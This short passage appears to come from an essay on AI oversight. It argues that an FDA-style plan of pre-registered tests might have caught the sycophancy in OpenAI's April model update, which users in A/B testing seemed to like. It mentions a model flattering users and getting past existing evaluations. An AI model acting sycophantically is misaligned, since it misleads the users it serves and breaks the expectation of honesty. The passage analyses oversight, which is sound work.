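A plan like the FDA's could have done more, because OpenAI would have had to write down its tests and show them to someone else before it saw any results. OpenAI's principles already discouraged sycophancy, so a careful reviewer might have asked how OpenAI planned to test for it. The plan would also have committed OpenAI to act on a failed test, even though users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But if the reviewer had accepted the tests OpenAI was already using, the April update could still have passed.
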